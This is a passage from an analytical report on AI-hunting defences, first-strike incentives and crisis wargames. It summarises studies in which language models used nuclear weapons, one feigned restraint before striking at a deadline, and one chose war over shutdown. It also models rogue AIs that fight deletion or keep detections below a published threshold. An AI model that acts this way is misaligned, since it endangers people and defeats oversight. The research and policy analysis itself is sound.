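| Cooperate with China | −60 | −30 |
| Protect own systems and investigate | −40 | −50 |

If officials think China is 68% likely to be responsible, mobilising is worth about −46, cooperating −50 and investigating −43, so they investigate. If they also fear that investigating will give the attacker time to strike again, the value of investigating falls by 10, to about −53, and mobilising becomes the best choice. There is still a 32% chance that they would be mobilising against a country whose help they need.

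Players looked for responses that would be right whoever was to blame. They named three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

None of these requires entering a foreign network. A defence limited to the lower rungs of the ladder described earlier could therefore begin before anyone had identified the attacker. A hunter that entered Chinese networks in the first turn might have ruled out cooperation before players learned they needed it.

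### Fighting back against the rogue AI

Once players knew a rogue AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted the government to build tools and write plans before such a crisis, including ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything.

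All four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI before a crisis. But players also feared that China or another state might take advantage of the emergency, and wanted ways to deter this. These aims could conflict, because Chinese officials might see American deterrent measures as preparation for an attack while the United States was asking them for help.

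Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Players also wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology so they could communicate with it. They treated bargaining as possible, although they had no idea what the AI might want.

The design of the exercise probably influenced these results. The facilitator asked players who was responsible, and in the scenario the government was already considering military action against suspected states, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed attribution. It is more informative that the groups judged the responses incompatible and tried to find measures that would work in every case.

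The exercise also resolved the players' main uncertainty by confirming after one week that AI agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to trace a much smaller break-in. A real committee might have to choose a response while still as uncertain as players were in the first turn. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, but the findings on this scenario come from four.

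### Governments that fall behind

People have also attacked first in simulations of the race to build advanced AI. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop whoever was ahead from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Company teams tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often gave it lower priority internally.

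These attacks were preventive. They fit the trailing attacker that MAIM's supporters usually imagine better than the leading attacker that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. The game shows that people playing a government can come to see such an attack as worthwhile, but not how often a real government would.

### Giving language models the decision

Researchers can use language models to repeat the same simulated crisis and count how often each outcome occurs. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models and human experts the same crisis. Both studies tested models that are now old.

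More recently, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reported a small rerun of the first experiment, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a nuclear crisis game. The largest test is in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026), which presents a benchmark built with the think tank CSIS.

| Experiment | Models | Size | Choices |
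|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 Base | 10 simulations for each model in each of three scenarios | 27 actions, including trade talks and nuclear attack |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 simulated games per configuration, compared with 48 human teams | 21 actions over two moves |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | 10 simulations per condition | The same 27 actions |
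| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
| Scale AI | Eight leading models | 151 scenarios and about 380,000 responses | In escalation questions, from no action to nuclear use |

In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, eight countries took several actions a day for two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, an average of 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 Base, which had not gone through safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues caution that it does not represent the models companies normally release, though people can sometimes remove a released model's safeguards.

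In one explanation, GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, justified "executing a full nuclear attack on Purple to neutralize their nuclear threat". The strike it described was preventive, because the stated reason was that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons and threatened Red's influence, not that Purple was about to attack. The models wrote such explanations before choosing their actions, but these may not reveal what determined the choices.

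Payne's newer models used nuclear weapons far more often. Two models, or two copies of one model, led rival nuclear powers and chose their moves at the same time. The table counts both sides when a model played itself, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 |
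| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

The accidents were built into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model. In two of these accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, respectively. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the same scenario, Claude once de-escalated after noting that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack.

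Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Powell's argument that a crisis can stay peaceful despite a first-strike advantage depends on leaders being willing to back down. If defensive AI systems shared these models' reluctance to concede, that source of stability would be missing.

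The models' choices may also reflect how the scenarios were worded. Every game about a shift in power included reasoning about acting before an opportunity closed. But Claude noted in one explanation that the scenario had described the opportunity as one that might not come again. The models were acting on a logic of preventive war that came partly from their instructions.

### Deadlines, goals and instructions

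GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of 6 results without a deadline and 8 of 8 with one. Against other models, it lost all 4 games without a deadline and won 6 of 8 with one. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline.

This fits the earlier model of an AI that knows when it will be deleted. A long record of calm behaviour is weak evidence of what a language model will do when its time is running out. Payne warns, however, that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

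Goals may matter just as much. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war in the first version, where they set their own aims, and again when one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

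League and Dawson therefore propose that a game's objectives cause escalation, not a general tendency in the models. Others blame training text that contains much more about threats and deterrence than about making peace. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot tell which explanation is right. Their models could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. If League and Dawson are right, ordering a model to remove every copy of a rogue AI could be more dangerous than ordering the same model to limit the damage.

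Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

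The result is encouraging because the change was simple, but the experiment used only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. An owner under pressure could also remove the instruction as easily as add it, particularly if the owner feared that restraint would let a rogue AI escape.

In Scale AI's test, adding sentences that increased the pressure for a nuclear strike had less effect than the deadline in Payne's game. The added sentences changed the rate of nuclear choices by at most about 8 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. One possible reason for the difference is that a deadline changes what a player can gain by waiting, whereas more urgent wording may leave the choices and their consequences the same.

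The country involved made a bigger difference. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a similar effect in an informal test. A model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, although the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 trials when the strike would kill American civilians, but struck in 27 of 32 when it would kill Chinese civilians.

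Fitoussi then had Claude play both sides of the same confrontation. Claude struck China in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. Two hunters built on the same model could therefore have very different strike thresholds. A rival could not learn how a hunter would behave by testing its own copy of the model unless it also knew the owner's instructions.

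Language models can respond differently to identical instructions. When Scale AI asked models each escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time on an average of 43% of questions. The most consistent model did so on 72% of questions and the least consistent on 25%. An owner whose hunter held back in one rehearsal of a crisis could not assume that it would hold back again.

### People and models in the same crisis

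Lamparth and colleagues compare people and models most directly. In their simulation, 214 experts advised the president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, players decided when the ships could fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they had to respond after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

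The models often behaved like the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, which could lead to a first strike by mistake.

Adding the president's priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Telling models that all the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When models wrote out a discussion among the players, the characters almost always agreed, whereas a member of a real committee might notice a mistake and object.

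Some teams of experts learned that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others learned that it was not, but this had no significant effect on the choices the researchers tested. The study may have had too few teams to detect a small effect. Still, the result is a warning that owners of AI-hunting defences might write the same rules for a reliable detector and a poor one.

People were not always more restrained than the models. After a de-escalatory first move, human teams acted aggressively in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so chance could explain some of the gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, and more like people, when they simulated a discussion before choosing.

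Other comparisons are less direct. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to act more cautiously or do more to de-escalate than their models did. They also cite research on older military games in which heavier use of computers led to more use of nuclear weapons. RAND's players asked for evidence and looked for measures that did not depend on who was guilty, while Payne's models never made a concession. This difference may come partly from the games themselves, because RAND's players could ask questions and invent responses, while Payne's models had to choose an action from a fixed list each turn.

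### From a game to a real crisis

Players in a simulation do not risk their families, careers or country, which may make them bolder than they would be in office. They may also be calmer, because they do not feel the fear that a real attack would cause. League and Dawson note that wargames bias players strongly towards action. Players who wait for two hours may feel that they have not taken part, even though waiting may be a sensible decision for an official in a real crisis.

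A model has even less at stake, and it is unclear whether it would choose differently if its answer controlled real weapons. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but the models could not see any. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) raises the more basic objection that even a model that reproduced human decisions would not capture how strange people can be. A simulated officer with average opinions might not have shared Petrov's reasons for doubting the 1983 alarm.

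Some games also use a language model as referee. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions to all the countries. If the referee exaggerated a threat, the countries would respond to something none of them had done. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games can fail. He argues that games run with language models should not guide military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now they should be used to look for failures in AI advisers.

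Small samples limit what the games can show about rare but disastrous choices. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war in 14 results, but a model that chose it 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Larger tests such as Scale AI's give more precise rates, but they use separate questions rather than a developing crisis, so they cannot show how two models would react to each other's mistakes.

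The experiments also leave out much of what makes AI-hunting defence unusual. Their models commanded countries with armies and nuclear weapons, and did not have to identify an unfamiliar program on somebody else's server or decide whether to delete it. Fitoussi's test comes closest to the rogue AI's position. He found that Grok, xAI's model, would drag its country into war rather than be switched off. This was a hypothetical choice in an informal test, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would treat real pursuers. Researchers could study the question properly by having hunting systems and their targets compete on isolated networks.

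Any such results would soon be out of date. Payne published his study of Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026, and by November Fitoussi was testing Sonnet 5.5. Fitoussi found that Sonnet 5.5 was reluctant to kill American civilians, but this reluctance was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, although the same company makes all three. An owner who replaced the model inside a hunter would have to repeat the tests, and a rival might not know that the model had been replaced.

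## Commitments and designs that could lower the incentive to strike first

The owner of a hunter AI can promise never to use it first, but a rival has little reason to believe this if the owner can secretly change the hunter's instructions in a minute. A commitment device makes a promise or threat believable by limiting what one can do later. For example, a company might give a court the only key that lets its hunter leave the company's network. Some designs need no promise because they change what a strike would achieve.

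Three questions help to judge any such proposal:

- Does it change a payoff, an error rate or the time available?
- Can the other side verify it?
- Would it hold in a crisis?

A promise may improve relations, but it gives a frightened owner no new reason to wait unless it changes the payoffs of striking first, the risk of error or the time available to decide. If rivals cannot see a safeguard, it may prevent accidents without making them less afraid.

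| Proposal | What it changes | Can a rival verify it? | Would it hold in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups, separate networks, manual controls | The loss from being struck, and the time available | Partly, through drills and audits | Yes, if staff have practised |
| Acting only on one's own network | The rival's risk of attack | Only if outsiders can inspect a technical limit | Not if the owner can lift the limit alone |
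| Hotlines and advance notice | Error rates and time | Partly, by testing the line | Only if people believe the messages |
| Inspections | Each side's estimate of the danger | Yes, within the inspectors' error rates | Not if the owner can expel the inspectors |
| Joint off-switch | Time, and how far a danger spreads | Yes, through tests | It depends on who holds the keys |
| Pledges of human control | Perhaps error rates | Hardly at all | Nobody knows |
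| Contract and property rights for AI | What an AI gains from peace | Partly, through court records | Only while both sides expect to keep trading |

### Surviving long enough to wait

Resilience raises *c*, the payoff from waiting while the other side strikes. In the earlier example, raising *c* moved the strike threshold from 14% to 50%. Offline backups, separate networks and manual controls all add resilience. At a water company, separate networks keep an intruder in the billing system away from the pumps, and manual controls let staff run the pumps with the computers off.

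Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that most protective measures are unconditional. An attacker has to take them into account whatever the defender later decides, so they don't depend on a believable threat or promise. But the defender pays for them in advance, and a single unprotected weakness can waste much of the money because the attacker chooses where to strike. Mueller also warns that a low chance of success may not deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If an attempt costs 1 and success is worth 200, it is worth making at any chance above 0.5%. Resilience may therefore do little to stop cheap attacks, but it still gives a potential victim less reason to strike first.

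Suppose two companies run the same detector, and one in five of its alarms about a rival's hunter is real. One company's defender must act within a minute, while the other's can wait an hour.

The vulnerable company will lose everything important within a minute if the attack is real, so it has no time to check whether an alarm is real. With the earlier payoffs, a company that strikes loses 40 if the attack is real and 10 if it is not, an average of 16. A company that waits loses 100 if the attack is real and nothing if it is not, an average of 20. The vulnerable company therefore strikes after every alarm.

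The resilient company loses 50 if it never answers a real attack, or 45 if it strikes back after an hour. It uses the hour to consult a separate sensor and ask the rival for evidence. Each check confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, and their errors are independent. The company strikes back only if both checks confirm the attack.

| Result of 1,000 alarms | Must act in a minute | Can wait an hour |
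|---|---|---|
| Strikes on real attackers | 200 | 162 |
| Strikes on harmless rivals | 800 | 8 |
| Real attacks left unanswered | 0 | 38 |
| Average loss per alarm | 16 | 9.3 |

The resilient company leaves 38 real attacks unanswered and still loses less. Only 1% of false alarms now end in a strike, so its rivals are much safer and have less reason to attack out of fear. If the second check repeated the first one's mistakes, however, the company would strike 80 harmless rivals instead of 8.

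Waiting an hour is riskier when the opponent is a rogue AI. An agent that doubles every ten minutes has 64 times as many copies after an hour. The company's backups protect its own systems while it waits, but not other people's.

### Limits on what a hunter may do

An owner could confine its defence to its own network, let it take only reversible steps on its own, and require a person to approve anything else. Reversible steps limit the damage from a false alarm, and they also give an AI that might be caught less reason to fight. In Saklakov's model, an AI facing a 10% risk of deletion per period is better off fighting if its chance of success is above 9%. If the defence instead pauses 10% of these AIs each period, saves a copy of each, and later restores nine in ten, the risk of permanent deletion falls to about 1%, and the AI needs a chance of success above 51%. This works only if the AI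 knows that the defence restores what it pauses.

A rival cannot easily check a limit that exists only in the hunter's instructions. A technical barrier, such as the absence of any connection through which the hunter could leave, is easier to inspect. An owner could also install a lock that takes a day to open, or give a second key to an outside organisation. Either would hold better in a crisis than a written policy, but a one-day lock would stop the owner from chasing a real rogue AI that day. An outside key-holder with staff on duty at all hours would cause less delay, but would be an effective check only if the staff examined each request instead of approving it automatically.

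Publishing a defensive AI's rules reassures rivals but also helps anyone trying to evade those rules. Mueller notes that explicit red lines can make a threat more credible but also let an opponent safely come close to them. A rogue AI that knew a defence reacted to ten suspicious connections an hour could limit itself to nine. Rivals mainly need to know where a hunter can go and what it can do there, so its owner could publish those limits and keep the detection rules secret. Even then, a rogue AI would learn which networks the hunter could not enter.

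### Warnings and hotlines

Two hunters that mistake each other for rogue AIs may stop fighting if their owners can talk within minutes. Better still, an owner could tell others in advance which networks its hunter will enter, when, and how to recognise it. But the notice has to reach whoever is watching the detector, as the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed. An attacker could also disguise an attack by announcing it as a clean-up operation.

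A message changes a decision only if a guilty party would find it hard to send. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is attacking it, and would strike if that chance were above 14%. An innocent rival would always deny attacking, and a guilty one would deny it nine times out of ten, so a denial lowers the company's estimate only to about 18%. If the rival instead provides logs that a guilty party could fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 2%.

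China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

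US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned US-China AI incident channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). As of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, says the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China wanted reciprocal rules so that neither side could set the definition alone.

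People can use a hotline to share only what they already know. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face on the day OpenAI's agents broke in, because it had not yet connected the break-in to its own test. A useful first message might therefore be a question with some evidence attached, and both sides would need to agree in advance that asking is not an admission of guilt.

Incident reports help over time by showing how often alarms are false and why. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers rehearse their escalation plans and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

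A planned British law would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An agent that doubled every hour unobstructed would make more than 16 million copies in that time. Such a report would come too late to contain that agent, but it could help other organisations recognise the next one.

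### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector who reads a defensive system's code can confirm its limits but may also learn how to evade it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and inspections thorough enough to distinguish them could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses.

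Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. Such markers could also help two hunters recognise each other on an infected server. But a rogue AI that stole a marker could pose as a hunter, so owners would need a way to cancel stolen markers quickly.

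An AI inspector might reveal less than a human one. Both sides would examine it, then run it on a sealed computer inside the inspected organisation. The inspector would read the hunter's code and logs and answer an agreed yes-or-no question, such as whether the hunter can leave its owner's network. The two sides would then erase the inspector's memory together. They would have to be confident that neither had planted hidden instructions in the inspector, and that the hunter actually runs the code the inspector read.

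Inspectors make mistakes too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a hunter is preparing an attack, and would strike first if it thought the chance was above 14%. The inspector flags 90% of hunters that are preparing an attack and 5% of harmless ones.

| Result | How often | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 78% | About 3% |
| Flag | 22% | About 82% |

Most inspections would reassure the rival, but 4% would flag a harmless hunter and could provoke the strike they were meant to prevent. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand that a flag leads to a second inspection by a different method. They would also need to agree on how often to inspect, since an owner can change the software as soon as the inspector leaves.

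### Who holds the off-switch?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development whenever people decide to. They want governments to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. They judge the risk of war to be low under a coordinated halt and high if countries restrain each other through threats of sabotage. But they say a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

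A joint switch changes the time available, because governments could stop a dangerous project while they investigated it. Its effect on first strikes depends on who can operate it:

- If each government can switch off the other's systems, the switch is itself a first-strike weapon.
- If both must agree, either can block a shutdown, including a government that believes it is winning the race.
- If each controls only its own systems, neither can disarm the other, but whoever stops first is at a disadvantage if the other carries on.

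The last arrangement could work if the governments stopped in small steps and each could see what the other had done. Two countries might each shut down a tenth of their largest training runs, check that the other had done the same, and then shut down more. If one cheated, the other would have lost little. This takes days or weeks, so it suits a race between governments better than a response to an agent that has already escaped.

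An off-switch for large data centres also would not shut down a rogue AI running on hijacked computers elsewhere. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Bessent. AsiaOne, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

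These pledges could lower error rates if a person carefully checks what the AI recommends. But they do not make a first strike less rewarding, and neither government can see whether the other's officers read the evidence before approving a strike. Deleting a program on a foreign server also might not count as a "major" military action, particularly if a company or an intelligence agency does it.

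An incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that human involvement may not be enough. Huxiu, citing CNN, says an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the incident.

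If this account is right, people were involved at every stage, so the operation would have satisfied a pledge that required only human involvement. A stronger pledge would require someone to check the original evidence and would give that person enough time and authority to stop the operation.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

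- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In early December this was still a proposal, and Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish draft standards before that month's G20 summit in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

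Incident reports and independent checks could reduce detection errors, and the G20 includes both China and the United States. But none of the four aims limits what a defensive AI system may do on foreign networks. A rule requiring notice before such a system enters another country's networks would address first strikes more directly, though governments that rely on secret access would probably resist it.

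### Safeguards that can provoke an attack

Supporters of MAIM and of the Rideout strategy disagree partly about whether hardening a data centre would provoke a rival. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

The pace of building defences may matter as much as the amount of protection they provide. In Powell's model, if fighting would destroy 10% of what the two sides are fighting over, a declining side attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. Protection that raised that chance by 60 points in one year would exceed this threshold, but six yearly steps of ten points would stay below it, provided the declining side could see that each step was no larger. Two rivals that strengthened their defences at the same pace might avoid shifting the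 balance at all.

Automatic retaliation makes a threat more credible because nobody can back out, but an automatic system will also retaliate against a false alarm. Mueller mentions the extreme version, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary "doomsday machine".

Suppose two owners have a 5% yearly chance of fighting because one of them deliberately attacks. Both install automatic retaliation, which cuts that chance to 1%. But each system has a 3% yearly chance of striking in response to a false alarm, so the total chance of a fight rises to about 7%. The systems would make the owners safer only if each one's yearly chance of a false strike were below about 2%. An automatic response that isolated the owner's own machines, without attacking anyone else's, would avoid most of this danger.

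Commitments can also fail because leaders value room for manoeuvre, as Mueller notes. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out specific threats. He expects rewards to work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. For example, an owner might share useful threat data with a rival every week and stop if the rival entered its network.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

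Since threats do little to restrain a misaligned AI that already expects deletion, Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace worth more to it.

The obvious remedy is a right not to be shut down, but they consider it neither robust nor credible, because a modest change in the payoffs can defeat it and humans may withdraw it. They trace both weaknesses to the same cause, which is that whatever the AI gains from the right, humans lose, so the more generous the right is, the more humans would gain by withdrawing it.

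Even in the example where it works, the right has the strange side effect that treating the AI better would make humans less safe. The AI obeys because obeying leaves it better off than fighting humans who would otherwise exploit it. If humans became kinder and left it alone, it could gain more by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein would prefer to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over certain wrongs. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and each side would get something it values more than what it gives up. The AI would need property rights to keep its earnings, and the right to sue so that others could not use threats to force it into bad bargains. A contract cannot secure peace directly, because if either side broke a promise not to destroy the other, there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case.

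In one model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from peace than it would have from attacking. The argument holds only if neither side knows when the last trade will be. Otherwise one side would plan to attack just before the last trade, the other would plan to attack before that, and so on back to the start, so trade would never begin.

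Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less, and say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed. But discounting can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. That total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, or about 3% a year with weekly trades. Hourly trades would allow a far steeper annual discount.

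The risk of deletion has the same effect as discounting future trade, because a deleted AI cannot trade. With weekly trades, a 5% yearly risk that a hunter deletes the AI by mistake would make attack the better choice. Legal rights would therefore work poorly alongside a defence that often deleted law-abiding AIs.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium. The strike threshold is about 83% if future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, but only about 9% if it is worth 5,100, so fear could still end a profitable relationship.

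Evidence from human societies gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Trade may restrain AI systems even less, because they could copy themselves and might expect to soon outperform humans at every task.

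In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) consider it a serious concern that letting misaligned AIs make contracts and own property would help them grow powerful enough to stop needing humans, but they think this is less likely than it seems. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and paying others to do the rest. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because it leaves more time for surgery.

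Comparative advantage shows that some trade can benefit both sides, but not that humans would earn enough to live on or that trading with them would be better than taking their land, electricity and computers. If an AI grew until a successful attack was worth 50,000, matching that value would take ten times as many trades. An AI that expected to reach that point might trade peacefully for years and then attack.

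A separate objection is that humans could lose control of an AI that has its own money and computing power. It could pursue aims its developers never approved, and they could no longer redirect all its work. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it from buying weapons, improving its own abilities or running influence campaigns. This works only while courts can find and seize the AI's assets. An AI that could hide its wealth, or overpower the people enforcing a fine, would still benefit from legal rights but could escape the penalties meant to restrain it.

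If small contracts were also used to negotiate with a rogue AI that is already hiding, its pursuers would need it to give up something it could not easily replace, such as access to a particular data centre. Revealing one copy at a time in return for computing time would limit how much each side had to trust the other. But an AI that can easily copy itself loses almost nothing by revealing a spare copy, and it could use the computing time to make more.
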